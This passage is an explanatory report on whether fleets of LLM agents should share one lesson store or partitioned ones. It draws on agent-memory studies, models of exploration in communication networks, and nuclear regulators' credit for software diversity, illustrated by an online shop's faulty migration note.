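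MemClaw sets agents' access by level. An agent at level 1 can write notes for its own group, at level 2 it can also read other groups' notes, and at level 3 it can write across groups. That order suits reliability as well as secrecy, because reading a wrong note from another group endangers mainly the reader's own work, while writing one into another group's partition endangers that whole group.

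### Task boundaries

Dividing a lesson store by task keeps each lesson in the setting where an agent learned it. If the shop had kept notes on overnight maintenance separate from notes on changes to the running site, the agent that renamed the payments column would not have seen the incorrect migration note. But this division doesn't protect agents from a lesson that is also wrong in its original setting, because every agent that does the same kind of task reads the same notes.

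The boundary also has to follow the condition that matters, which here was whether the site was running. A partition for database changes would have included both of the shop's migrations. To separate them, someone would have had to know that this condition mattered, and the model that wrote the note had missed it.

*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for dividing lesson stores by task. It introduces a benchmark of 382 workplace tasks across six professional roles. A model refined a skill for handling PDF files, using either project managers' tasks or data scientists' tasks. With the version refined on their own tasks, scores rose by 11.7 points for project managers and 6.2 for data scientists. When the two roles swapped versions, scores fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers mostly need summaries from a PDF, while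 data scientists need its data, so advice that suits one role suits the other poorly. The published comparison covers only this skill, and others may transfer better between roles.

Coding lessons transferred better in *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026). The study tested a coding agent on six benchmarks, from short programming puzzles to machine-learning research, and on each one gave it only memories from the other five. Average success with GPT-5-mini rose from 52.3% to 56.0%, and two other models gained 2.6 and 1.8 points. The published scores imply about 490 tasks in all, so GPT-5-mini solved about 18 more tasks.

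Most of the useful memories were about working habits, such as inspecting the files before editing them and writing a quick test afterwards. Specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the cases in which memory turned a failure into a success. Larger collections of memories also helped more than smaller ones. Dividing a store therefore has a drawback, because an agent that can search only its own partition is less likely to find a helpful note.

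Kim and colleagues also looked at tasks that the agent solved without memory but failed with it. Some memories resembled the new task only superficially and led the agent to make wrong assumptions. Others led it to trust its own superficial checks instead of the official requirements. In a third group, the agent applied a good practice where it did not belong, such as using a routine for writing R files in a C++ task. More elaborate retrieval, in which a model chose among 20 candidate memories or rewrote them for the task, led to lower success than a plain similarity search.

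The two studies are compatible if general habits transfer well between tasks and detailed procedures don't. GPT-5-mini averaged 56.0% with short pieces of general advice and 53.4% with raw records of commands. A company could therefore share general advice across tasks and keep procedures within each kind of task. But a wrong rule can look like general advice. For example, "Rename database columns in one migration" is short and abstract, but it is dangerous because the model left out the condition under which it was true.

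Writing notes that each cover one step instead of a whole task may reduce the need to divide a lesson store. In *Break It Down, Pass It On*, Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) compared notes on whole tasks with notes on single steps, using 11 models and three benchmarks. Compared with having no memory, whole-task notes lowered average success by 1.2 points as text and 4.1 as code, while single-step notes raised it by 1.9 points as text and 0.5 as code. Agents that normally used whole-task notes also did better with single-step notes on every benchmark, so the improvement did not depend on how the agent organised its work. A single-step note contains less detail from the original task that could mislead an agent working on another.

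*From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 widely used skill packages and found that 96.8% mixed at least two of four kinds of content: planning rules, practical tips, tool instructions and scripts. A company that wanted to share the planning rules and keep the scripts local would have to split most packages first.

### Model-family boundaries

A lesson can be right for one model and wrong for another. A weak model may write a note to avoid a method it often gets wrong, and the note then discourages a stronger model that would have used the method well. If each model family reads only notes from its own runs, such workarounds stay with the models that need them. Agents within a family still share a model and a store, however, and families may share an evaluator or a task specification.

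In *WikiSkill*, Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026) had models develop skills from their own experience on five benchmarks, then gave those skills to other models. In the published scores, skills from another model were better than none in 49 of 56 combinations of model, source and benchmark. A model's own skills had only a slight advantage over another model's, which were better in 23 of 54 comparisons, worse in 28 and equal in three.

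The two largest losses came from the spreadsheet skills of the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-4B. With those skills, Gemini-3.5-Flash completed 18.1% of spreadsheet tasks, compared with 50.5% with no skills and 76.6% with its own. The small model had learned to issue Python commands one line at a time and to follow special rules for converting text, which helped it avoid errors. Gemini could have written one complete script, but the skills led it to work in many small steps, and it could use up its allowance before finishing.

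A validation test did not prevent this. Tang and colleagues accept a new skill only if it raises the score on a separate set of tasks, but they run that test on the same model that is developing the skill. The workarounds passed because they helped the small model, whose spreadsheet score rose from 14.6% to 21.1%. A company should therefore test a skill on every model that will read it before sharing it.

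Dividing stores by model family may also be a mistake. Qwen-3.6-27B, a larger model from the same family, scored 40.6% with the small model's spreadsheet skills, about the same as with none. It scored 76.0% with skills from Gemini-3.5-Flash, a model from another company. On these tasks, dividing by model strength would have been more useful than dividing by family. But in mathematics, that division would have kept the small model's skills from Gemini, whose score they raised from 33.0% to 67.5%.

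Two other studies found milder effects. In Kim and colleagues' coding tests, models did better with another model's memories than with no memory in all four pairings. On average, those memories were less useful than the model's own in three pairings and equally useful in the fourth. Yu and colleagues developed a memory from the failures of one mid-sized model and gave it unchanged to three frontier models. On retail tasks, it raised Claude Opus 5's score by 15.6 points and Gemini 3.7 Flash's by a statistically uncertain 4.8, in addition to the gain for GPT-5.6 Sol described earlier. On airline tasks, the changes ranged from −1.5 to 7.0 points. The memory also included a system for tracking unfinished goals, so the gains did not come from lessons alone.

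Belikova and colleagues provide the strongest case for pooling. Agents scored 73.1% on test tasks with skills developed from several models' records together, and between 36.0% and 59.4% with skills developed from a single model's records. One plausible reason is that the skill's writer needs records from several models to see whether a problem recurs across them, which suggests it lies in the task, or appears in only one, which suggests a quirk of that model.

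This result and the Gemini failure therefore concern different kinds of sharing. Pooling the records gives the skill's author more evidence, while copying a finished skill passes on conclusions from one model's experience. A company could let a skill-writing process read every family's records and still test the finished skill separately on each model. But when Belikova and colleagues compared five skill-writing systems on one task and on five, the wider experience improved results on new tasks for three systems and worsened them for two.

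### How much joint failure separation can remove

All these studies measure average success, and none counts how often two agents fail on the same task. The following derivation extends the earlier comparison of shared and separate stores to all of a fleet's tasks. It is not from the published literature, and nobody has tested it on a fleet.

Let θ(*x*, *s*) be the probability that an agent fails on task *x* when it reads store *s*. The contents of a store depend partly on chance, so treat *s* as random. Assume that two agents given the same task and the same store fail independently. As with shared tests, the extra joint failures on a task then equal a variance, here taken across stores. Compared with separate stores that the same process filled independently, and averaged over tasks, a shared store therefore adds

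E_x[Var_s θ(*x*, *s*)]

to the joint failure rate. Separate stores remove this term and nothing else. A task that is hard whatever the store contains is still hard for both agents.

Suppose a store is good with probability 0.95, in which case an agent fails on 2% of tasks, and otherwise bad, in which case it fails on 50%. To isolate the effect of the store, suppose also that all tasks are equally hard. Each agent then fails on average with probability

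0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.044.

Two agents with a shared store both fail with probability

0.95 × 0.02² + 0.05 × 0.5² = 0.0129,

and two with separate stores with probability 0.044² = 0.0019. Separation cuts joint failures by 85%.

Separate stores help less if some tasks are hard for every agent. In the earlier example, column renames that the shop's rubric describes badly were 2% of its tasks, and agents got them wrong 90% of the time. If notes don't change that error rate, these tasks add 0.0162 to the joint failure rate whether the store is shared or separate. The totals become 0.0288 with a shared store and 0.0181 with separate ones, so separation now removes only 37% of joint failures.

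Separate stores also contain less experience, which makes each agent less reliable. In the example with equally hard tasks, suppose agents with a good but smaller store fail on a share *g* of tasks instead of 2%. Separation still reduces joint failures as long as

(0.95*g* + 0.025)² < 0.0129,

which holds until *g* reaches about 0.093. At that point each agent fails on 11.3% of tasks on average instead of 4.4%. Hu and colleagues' largest measured gain from sharing was 4.10 percentage points per step of a web task. If the shop lost about as much per task, *g* would be 0.06. Joint failures would still fall by almost half, to 0.0067, but each agent's average failure rate would nearly double, to 8.2%.

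The shop gains from this trade-off if a second agent reviews each migration, because customers suffer only when both agents fail. If agents work alone, nearly twice as many migrations fail, and the shop gains only if it is much more worried about many failures at once than about the total number.

The boundary also has to separate a writer from its reviewer. Dividing stores by tenant or by task does not do this, because both agents work for the same shop on the same migration. Dividing them by model family does so only if the two agents run on different families. To protect itself from its own wrong notes, the shop would have to give reviewers a separate store, whatever other boundaries it drew.

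### Twenty stores and a shared author

For agents that work alone, separate stores change the size and frequency of bad episodes. Suppose a fleet has 20 stores of equal size, each independently bad with probability 0.05. The chance that at least one is bad is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

With one shared store, the company would have a bad store only 5% of the time, but that store would affect the entire fleet. The expected share of agents with a bad store is also 5% with 20 stores, though most agents are usually unaffected. The chance that four or more of the 20 stores are bad at once is 1.6%.

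A bad store is also easier to find when there are others to compare it with. Suppose 50 agents read each store and each agent does one task a day. Together, the agents using a good store will fail about once a day, and those using a bad one 25 times. The company would see the difference within a day if it counted failures correctly. With only one store, it could compare its agents only with their own past, and a rise in failures might be due to a change in the work.

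These figures depend on the stores going wrong independently, which is doubtful. Suppose several of the shop's partitions each receive a record of a column rename during overnight maintenance. The same base model reads each record and the same evaluator approves the lesson drawn from it, so the partitions may well all end up with the same wrong rule, even though they shared no notes.

Some direct evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who built two versions of the component that turns failures into new lessons, one on Claude Code and one on a separate agent system, with no code in common. Given the same 16 failed tasks, both versions produced nearly the same repair. Each added a record of whether the customer had authorised a request, a check before the agent acted and advice against escalating cases unnecessarily. The resulting agents' success rates differed by 1.45 points, well within the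 variation between repeated runs.

This suggests that changing who writes the lessons adds little variety if the evidence stays the same. Separate partitions would receive different evidence, so the experiment does not show that they would reach the same conclusions. It does suggest that a company should check how much the partitions' work differs before counting them as independent. If twenty partitions all do the same job, such as renaming columns at night, they might provide little more protection than one.

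A simple adjustment shows how much is at stake. Suppose that half the time, habits of the shared model and evaluator make all the stores good or all of them bad together, and that otherwise the stores turn out independently. Each store is still bad with probability 0.05. Two agents with separate stores then both fail with probability

0.5 × 0.0129 + 0.5 × 0.0019 = 0.0074,

which is nearly four times the figure for fully independent stores. The chance that all 20 stores are bad at once is 2.5%, only half the chance that a single shared store is bad. Without the link between stores, it would be effectively zero.

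### Designs between one store and many

A company can combine local stores with a common one. Agents could write to their local store, and a reviewer could copy a note into the common store once it had proved useful. A wrong note would then mislead only one group, unless the reviewer approved it and made it a common cause of failure for the whole fleet. The review should therefore require evidence that the original group could not supply, such as success in another group that works under different conditions. For the migration note, that would mean a trial on a running site.

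Researchers already use automatic versions of this review. Belikova and colleagues replace a skill with its revised version only if the revision improves validation results by a set margin. Small validation sets make this kind of check less reliable. When Yu and colleagues ran the same memory twice on 10 to 14 validation tasks, the results could differ by about 12 points in either direction. Their test rejected 18 revisions, at least three of which later proved to be clear improvements when tested on 86 other tasks.

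The same noise could let a harmful note through. If agents succeed on 75% of tasks, a company would need about 600 tasks with the note and 600 without it for a five-point drop to equal two standard errors. Even a large test can miss a rare condition. If 2% of the shop's jobs are renames on a running site, a random set of 12 validation tasks has a 78% chance of containing none. Choosing tests for each note would be better than relying on a general sample.

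Promotion also makes it more important to know where notes came from, since the shop may later have to withdraw one from every group. Margalit and colleagues stored 50 chains of four notes, with each note linked to the one before, and MemClaw traced every chain back to its start with the right author at each step. But the test program supplied those links, and in real use the agent or its harness would have to record them.

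Staged release adds a second check after the review: the company releases a note to a few agents and watches their results before widening access. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents get a note first, each uses it once a day, and the group normally has one failure a day. If the note makes half of all uses fail, the company will see about 25 failures on the first day and can withdraw it. If the note adds only one failure in 50 uses, the total rises from one a day to two, and it could take a week to distinguish that increase from chance.

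Releasing a note in stages also spreads its failures over time, which gives the company a warning that simultaneous release would not. The warning comes only if the first agents meet the conditions in which the note is dangerous. If they all worked at night, the migration note would pass every stage and fail only when the whole fleet had it. The company would also miss the warning if its evaluator mistook broken migrations for successes.

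With overlapping subsets, each agent reads several stores but not all of them. The table assumes 20 independent stores, each bad with probability 0.05, and gives each agent a random selection:

| Stores each agent reads | Share of agents that one bad store reaches | Chance that an agent reads at least one bad store | Chance that two agents have a store in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
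| 2 | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| 5 | 25% | 23% | 81% |
| 20 | 100% | 64% | 100% |

Reading five stores gives an agent far more experience than reading one, and a bad store still affects only a quarter of the fleet. But most pairs of agents then share a store, and each agent is more than four times as likely to encounter a bad one. The table assumes that good notes never correct bad ones, which overstates the risk, but it also leaves out the errors that agents can spread by writing notes. An agent that follows a wrong note from one store may write a similar note in a second, and agents that read the second store may carry it to a third. Restricting each agent to writing in one store would slow this spread but not stop it.

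Belikova and colleagues propose another compromise but have not tested it. A shared skill stays fixed, and each role, task or model gets its own short introduction that adapts the skill to it. This could prevent losses like those from the swapped PDF skills while keeping the pooled experience behind the main text. However, a mistake in the main text would still reach every agent whose introduction didn't happen to contradict it.

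For the shop, reviewed promotion followed by staged release looks more promising than overlapping subsets, which permanently limit how many agents can read even a good note. Promotion and staged release limit access only while a note is unproven, so the shop keeps more of the benefit of sharing, provided its tests include a running site.

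## How communication networks affect exploration

Reviews and staged release protect a fleet from wrong notes, but sharing can do harm even when every note in the store is true. Agents that see one another's results immediately may all settle on the first decent answer and stop looking for a better one.

Researchers who study group problem-solving describe this as a tension between exploration (trying something new) and exploitation (using the best thing already known). They represent a group as a network that links any two members who see each other's results. One lesson store for a whole fleet is close to a complete network, in which every member is linked to every other. Partitions remove many of those links.

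### Copying the best answer so far

Suppose the online shop's agents want to speed up the nightly import of suppliers' price lists. They can load rows in large batches, run several loads in parallel, and switch off the table's index during the import. With none of these changes, the import handles 3,000 rows a minute. Large batches alone raise that to 6,000, but adding either of the other two changes then cuts it to 4,000. Switching off the index alone gives 4,000 rows a minute, adding parallel loading raises that to 5,000, and adding large batches as well raises it to 10,000.

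An agent that starts with large batches and tries one change at a time gets stuck at 6,000. An agent that starts by switching off the index can reach 10,000. But if the second agent reads the first one's note before improving further, it will copy the 6,000 solution and get stuck there too, even though the note is accurate. If it reads the note a week later, it will probably have reached 10,000 already, and the first agent can copy its solution instead.

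Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, simulated groups working on larger problems of this kind. They represented each problem as a rugged landscape, where each point is a possible solution and its height is that solution's quality. The landscape has many peaks because the parts of a solution interact. In each round, an agent copies a network neighbour that has a better solution. If no neighbour does, the agent changes one part of its own solution and keeps the change if it helps.

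Dense networks did better at first because good solutions reached everyone quickly. But their agents soon held the same solution and had nothing left to copy. In sparse networks, distant agents had time to improve different solutions before the best one reached them, and these groups did better in the long run.

The result depends on interactions between the settings. If each change to the import helped or hurt by the same amount whatever the other settings were, an agent could always reach the best combination by improving one setting at a time, and early copying would do no lasting harm.

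### Giving up on the better option

Sharing can also stop a group from collecting the evidence that would correct its mistakes. Zollman (2007) studied this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* using a bandit model, in which people learn about an option only by using it.

In his example, four medical researchers compare a new treatment with an old one that they understand well. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment she thinks is better, so only the last two try the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but a trial of it gives a discouraging result 40% of the time. If it were worse, the figure would be 60%.

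A discouraging result therefore multiplies a researcher's odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. The most optimistic researcher starts with odds of 0.66/0.34, or 1.94. Both trials go badly with probability 0.4² = 0.16. If she then knows only her own result, her odds fall to 1.29, a probability of 0.56, and she tries the new treatment again. If she also hears about her colleague's result, her odds fall to 0.86, a probability of 0.46. She and everyone else then stop trying the new treatment, so they get no further evidence that could change their minds.

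Zollman's example stops after one round, but the same rules also give the long-run chances. If the four researchers share everything, they all give up once discouraging results outnumber encouraging ones by two. The chance that this ever happens is (0.4/0.6)², or 44%. If they share nothing, the researcher who started at 0.51 gives up once discouraging results lead by one, which has a 67% chance of happening. The most optimistic researcher gives up once they lead by two, which has a 44% chance. The chance that both give up is 30%.

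Isolation thus makes it more likely that somebody keeps using the better treatment. But the two sceptical researchers, if isolated, would never try it, however well it worked for the others. A sparse network is a compromise because it slows the spread of misleading results from unlucky trials while still letting researchers learn of the treatment's successes.

Something similar may have happened with stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in their stomachs. He had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly. His report was accurate about what he saw, much like the shop's migration note, but it led most researchers to give up the idea that bacteria caused ulcers, and few returned to it for more than 20 years.

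Zollman simulated groups of up to about ten researchers in three networks, running each case 10,000 times. In the ring, each researcher shares results with two neighbours. The wheel is a ring with one member who also shares with everyone. In the complete network, everyone shares with everyone else. The ring settled on the better option most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. With ten researchers, two options with success rates of 0.5 and 0.501, and 1,000 trials per researcher in each round, the ring settled on the better option about 97% of the time and the complete network about 89%. Zollman warns against taking these absolute figures too seriously, because they change with the options' success rates.

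The complete network was much faster, however. Among all possible networks of six researchers, the five fastest were complete or nearly so, while four of the five most reliable would split in two if they lost any one link. Zollman found that the total number of links predicted failure but that differences in how many links each researcher had did not, although the wheel might suggest that a central hub causes failure.

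He found in later work that stubbornness could replace sparse links. Researchers with strong initial beliefs don't abandon an option after a short run of bad results, so the group can share more without settling on one option too early. But stubborn researchers who rarely hear from one another may never agree.

### How hard the problem has to be

Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model while varying the better option's success rate from 0.501 to 0.7, the trials per round from 1 to 6,000 and the group size from 4 to 100. The ring had an advantage in only a small part of this range, with few researchers, few trials per round and little difference between the options, and was just slower elsewhere.

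If a researcher runs 1,000 trials of an option that succeeds 50.1% of the time, there is about a 46% chance that the batch will contain fewer than 500 successes, which misleadingly suggests that the option fails more often than it succeeds. If the option succeeds 51% of the time, the chance of a misleading batch is 25%, and it drops to only about 2% when ten researchers pool their batches. At 60%, a misleading batch of 1,000 practically never occurs, so a sparse network has almost no misleading results to keep from spreading.

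This also limits how much harm the effect can do. A group that keeps an option with a success rate of 50% when it could have had one with a rate of 50.1% loses an average of one success per thousand trials. The danger is greater with few trials, because a difference that matters can be hard to see. In ten trials, an option that succeeds 60% of the time gets fewer than five successes about one time in six.

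The shop's nightly import is an easy problem because agents run it often and can measure its speed. Two ways of renaming a column on a running site would be harder to compare if the job came up only ten times a year and failures were rare. Rosenstock and colleagues think that communities with hard problems have better remedies than reducing communication. For the shop, the obvious remedy is to collect more evidence before it drops a method.

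### Experiments with people

Mason and Watts (2012) tested Lazer and Friedman's prediction and got the opposite result. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) describes the design. Groups of 16 people searched a map for its highest point over 15 rounds. In each round, everyone chose a spot, received a score equal to its height, and saw the choices and scores of three neighbours. The eight networks differed in the average distance a discovery had to travel between two players, which ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 links. Groups with shorter average distances scored higher, even on complex maps.

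When He and colleagues analysed 232 games from the experiment, scores were 4.65 points lower for each extra link of average distance, or about 8 points lower in the network with the longest average distance than in the one with the shortest. If distance made no difference, a slope this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time in an analysis of individual games, but about 8% of the time in an analysis of the eight network averages. Longer distances probably do go with lower scores, but the analysis of individual games overstates how certain this is.

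Mason and Watts thought that people differed from the simulated agents because they copied their neighbours only partly and imprecisely, which preserved some variety. The experiment's design probably mattered too. The score added up all 15 rounds, which rewarded a fast start, while the sparse networks in the simulation did better only in the long run. Each player also had just three neighbours out of a possible 15, so the experiment compared sparse networks with one another. It did not test a group in which everybody saw everything, which is the closest match to a fleet-wide store.

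*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) compared fully and partly connected groups of the same size on a computer task in which players built on earlier discoveries. Members of fully connected groups copied the most successful player and soon resembled one another. Partly connected groups kept more variety and reached complex solutions that the fully connected groups never found. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* reports a similar result from a 2020 experiment in a data-science competition. In every trial, groups whose networks spread information slowly outperformed those whose networks spread it quickly.

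Instead of removing links, a group can also have its members share less often. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) asked groups of three to find the shortest route through a set of cities. In some groups, members saw one another's routes in every round. In others, they saw them only in some rounds or never. Constant contact raised the average quality of routes but made groups less likely to find the best one. Groups with intermittent contact had a high average and found the best route about as often as groups with no contact. Their routes improved most when members saw one another's work after a period apart.

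They also found that when players could save their own best route and reload it later, the average rose and exploration fell, much as with constant contact. A lesson store may therefore narrow an agent's search even if no other agent reads it.

### What agents copy

*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) offers one way to reconcile these results. Its simulated agents searched rugged landscapes for 200 rounds under different copying rules. When agents copied the contact with the best solution, slower networks did better, as Lazer and Friedman had found. When agents copied the most common solution among their contacts, faster networks did better. The second rule itself slows the spread of new solutions, because several agents have to find the same one before others will copy it.

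How the harness ranks notes determines which of these rules a fleet follows. If it ranks them by the success rate of the agents that used them, agents in effect copy the best performer, and the case for limiting links is stronger. Ranking notes by how many agents arrived at them separately is closer to having agents follow the majority.

The effect of a network also depends on what its members exchange. *Copy or collaborate?*, a modelling study from 2025, compares agents that copy a neighbour's solution with agents that combine different skills to develop a solution together. It concludes that this difference can also explain why some studies find that fast networks work better and others find that slow ones do. Most lesson stores support only copying, because the agent that wrote a note has usually finished its work by the time another reads it.

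Exploration also has little value when any answer will do as long as everyone uses the same one. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) studies how language-model agents form such arbitrary conventions, where the risk is that a population splits into groups with different local norms. If half of the shop's agents call a column "customer_id" and the other half call it "cust_id", the variety does harm and has no benefit.

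### Language-model agents on the same map

The review *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) reports that groups of language models work best in moderately sparse networks. Agents with too few links cannot pool what they know, while too many links spread every error to the whole group. Because this result reflects both spreading errors and lost exploration, it doesn't show how much sharing harms performance when all the notes are true.

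He and colleagues came closer to isolating that drawback by repeating Mason and Watts's game with 16 agents, all running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They used the same eight networks and 60 new maps of varying difficulty, for 480 games in each condition. In the prompt, they told each agent that it was one of several in a network and that its goal was to maximise its own total score.

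Agents chose the exact centre of the map as their first move in 7,677 of 7,680 cases. A group of 16 therefore began the second round knowing the height of one spot instead of 16. On the hardest maps, about 5% of spots scored 80 or more. Sixteen random choices would have a 56% chance of including at least one of these spots, compared with 5% for the centre alone, assuming the centre is no better than anywhere else.

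He and colleagues then changed only the first prompt, adding a sentence that told agents to choose their first spot at random. The average score over the game rose by 9.44 points out of 100, while the choice of network made a difference of less than 3 points. Groups that started at random found a spot worth at least 99 in 62–76% of games, depending on the difficulty, compared with 25–54% for groups that started in the centre.

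With random starts, which gave the agents different things to share, scores fell by 1.37 points for each extra link in the average distance between agents. People's scores also fell with distance. With the usual start, the experiment detected no effect of the network. Slower networks did not do better on harder maps with either kind of start, contrary to what Lazer and Friedman would have predicted.

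The agents also converged more than people did. By the last round, the average distance between two agents' choices had fallen to 2–3 squares on a map about 100 squares wide, compared with 10 for people. He and colleagues report that agents with random starts copied a neighbour 86% of the time, while people did so 54% of the time. That measure overstates copying because it counts any choice close to a neighbour's previous one, including when an agent stays put after its group has gathered in one place.

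Gathering in one place is harmless if that place scores well. He and colleagues also tested agents that used a statistical method to balance trying uncertain spots with returning to good ones. These agents ended up just as close together, but they had found a spot worth at least 99 in 91–99% of games. They also copied more selectively. The correlation between how often an agent copied and how much it scored was 0.87–0.90 for these agents, 0.69 for people, and 0.25 for the language-model agents that started in the centre.

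The experiment used one model and one style of prompt on a simple game, and a stronger model might well start somewhere other than the centre. Every agent again had three neighbours, so this experiment does not test a fleet-wide store either.

### Where the variety comes from

All the arguments for sparse networks depend on the group having some variety to preserve. Zollman's simulated researchers draw their first beliefs at random, so each has an even chance of favouring the new treatment. In a group of four, the chance that nobody favours it is 1/16, or about 6%. If the four were copies sharing one randomly drawn belief, the chance would be 50%. When nobody favours the new treatment, nobody tries it, so there are no results from it to share and no arrangement of links can help.

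Copies of a language model do vary somewhat, because their output usually has a random element and, in a fleet, they work on different tasks. But the 7,677 identical first moves show how little they can vary. If a company divides its store to preserve exploration, the agents in every partition may still explore the same few ideas.

One could try to create variety through the agents' instructions, as He and colleagues did. That was easy on a map, where an agent can pick any of about 10,000 squares at random. A migration has no list of possible designs, so the model has to think of the alternatives itself. In Nogueira and colleagues' coding tests, varying the prompt did little to improve the results of voting, and mixing base models helped more. Mixing models may also help exploration more than varying prompts does, but no published experiment appears to have tested mixed models on different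 communication networks.

Fleets also differ from the simulated groups in what their members remember. Zollman's researchers carry their own beliefs from one round to the next, so the optimist in his example can persist when she hears no bad news from others. An agent often starts a task with only its base model and the notes the harness retrieves. Cutting such an agent off from the others for a week preserves an independent view only if it keeps private notes during that week.

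For the shop, intermittent sharing would therefore mean giving each group of agents its own notes and merging them at intervals. A scheduled process such as Anthropic's dreaming could do the merging. The intervals would have to be long enough for groups to get past their first decent answer, which takes several nights in the import example. Keeping the runners-up when merging would also help, because if the store held only the fastest import method, every group would start again from the same point. And if Nagaraj and Lee are right that agents follow one another more closely under stress, the shop should avoid merging just before a sale.

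A company can order some of its members to keep exploring, which a scientific community mostly cannot do. The researchers in Zollman's example abandon the new treatment because each always uses whatever looks best to her. The shop could instead reserve 5% of jobs for the method that currently looks second best. Suppose its agents do 1,000 similar jobs a day and the first method fails 1% of the time. If the second method fails 3% of the time, the 50 reserved jobs would add about one failure a day. After 20 days the shop would have 1,000 trials of the second method, with about 30 failures, compared with about 10 if it were as good as the first.

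Reserved jobs work less well for rare tasks, where the risk of giving up too soon is greatest. If the shop renames a column on a running site ten times a year, reserving 5% of those jobs gives it only one every two years. It would learn much faster by trying both methods on a copy of the site, where a failed migration wouldn't prevent customers from paying.

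## How much credit safety regulators give for software diversity

A company that runs different kinds of agents, or gives them separate lesson stores, will want to count that as protection before anything has gone wrong. Safety regulators have had to decide for decades how much protection engineers may claim from software diversity in reactors and airliners, an allowance called credit.

A regulator can give credit in two ways. It may accept a claim that the system fails less often than any one version in it, or it may demand less of each version because another backs it up. Suppose the online shop has a writer and a reviewer on different base models, and each gets one migration in 100 wrong. With the first kind of credit, the shop would claim that only one migration in 10,000 is bad and reaches customers. With the second, it would test each agent less thoroughly than an agent that worked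 alone.

Both claims depend on how often the two agents fail together. For the most dangerous systems, nobody can find that out by testing.

### Why testing cannot supply the number

Suppose a flight-control program must fail no more than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Showing with 95% confidence that a program meets this target would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, since the chance of seeing none in *T* hours at the target rate is e^(−*T*/1,000,000,000). Ten thousand copies running day and night would need about 34 years to complete those hours.

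Butler and Finelli considered a shortcut in which developers fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. They applied it to data on six programs, assuming a slow system that handles one input a minute and tests that run a thousand times faster than normal use. Finding the last fault that had to be removed would still have taken 19 to 66 years.

If software versions failed independently, testing each one separately could show that the combined system has a very low failure rate. For example, a tester running one execution a second could establish in about five weeks that a version fails once in a million executions. If three such versions fail independently, the probability that two or more fail together is about 3 × 0.000001² per execution, or about one in 100 million over the 3,600 executions in an hour. Without independence, the tester could conclude from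 the same measurements only that the hourly failure probability is between zero and about 1%.

Long testing can even make a false assumption of independence look sound. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and coincident failures occur once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no coincident failure. An engineer who took that as evidence of independence would claim a failure rate more than 300 times lower than the true one.

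Experiments such as Knight and Leveson's can therefore show that versions do not fail independently, but no feasible experiment can show that their failures are independent enough for an airliner. Butler and Finelli considered two options, accepting a less demanding target or no longer expecting experiments to confirm that software meets the original one, and found neither appealing.

The shop has an easier task because its target is modest. About 3,000 realistic test migrations without a joint failure would give 95% confidence that the writer and reviewer fail together in fewer than 1 in 1,000 migrations.

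### Assuming the failure instead of estimating it

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) mostly avoids estimating the probability that a shared software defect will disable a safety system. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (revision 9, 2024), which NRC staff use to review applications, states that traditional design analysis cannot predict this probability, but that engineers can work out the consequences. An applicant therefore assumes that the failure has happened and examines how the rest of the plant would respond.

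In 1969, before safety systems were digital, the NRC's predecessor asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for common-mode failures. Rules from 1971 call for diversity in protection systems "to the extent practical". The Commission set out its policy for digital systems in July 1993. According to the NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087*, applicants had to analyze each postulated common-mode failure together with each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse means of performing that function or a different function that would suffice. The applicant had to document why the same failure was unlikely to disable the backup. Operators also needed controls and displays, independent of the safety computers, for starting critical safety functions by hand.

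In return, the Commission relaxed some requirements. It considered these failures less likely than the events engineers normally design a plant for, so applicants could analyse them with realistic assumptions instead of conservative ones. The backup did not have to meet the standards for safety equipment if it was good enough for the job. The Commission also replaced some of its staff's detailed demands, such as the one for hardwired backup controls, with general guidance.

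In 2022 the staff asked the Commission to let applicants use risk estimates to justify their designs, including designs with no diverse automatic backup (Dorman, 2022, *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*). The Commission approved this with edits in May 2023.

Veil (2023) issued the new policy text to the staff in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*. An applicant may now show that a common-cause failure is reasonably prevented, that the plant can cope with it, or that it adds little to the plant's risk. A diverse backup is required only if the failure is significant to risk and the applicant has not shown that other measures are adequate.

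Diversity still has an advantage under the new policy. An applicant who relies on another technique has to demonstrate that it works, with stronger evidence for greater risks. An applicant who uses a diverse backup mainly has to document a reason to think that it will not share the failure. Given how often separately written programs have failed together, a careful reviewer should want that reason to include more than the fact that the two systems come from different suppliers.

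These rules could soon change. In May 2025 an executive order directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance, according to Power Magazine. The NRC has since proposed a formal definition of "beyond design basis event", the class to which it assigns digital common-cause failures. In March 2026 it released two draft volumes of *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*.

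### Ruling a failure out

The most credit the NRC gives for diversity is to let an applicant drop a common-cause failure from the analysis. The NRC allows this only if each diverse part of the system can perform the safety function without the others. The parts must not share a power supply, memory, data bus or communications module whose failure could disable the function. They also must not share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all. Each part must be reliable in the conditions under which the plant would need it, and the operator must check periodically that it still works.

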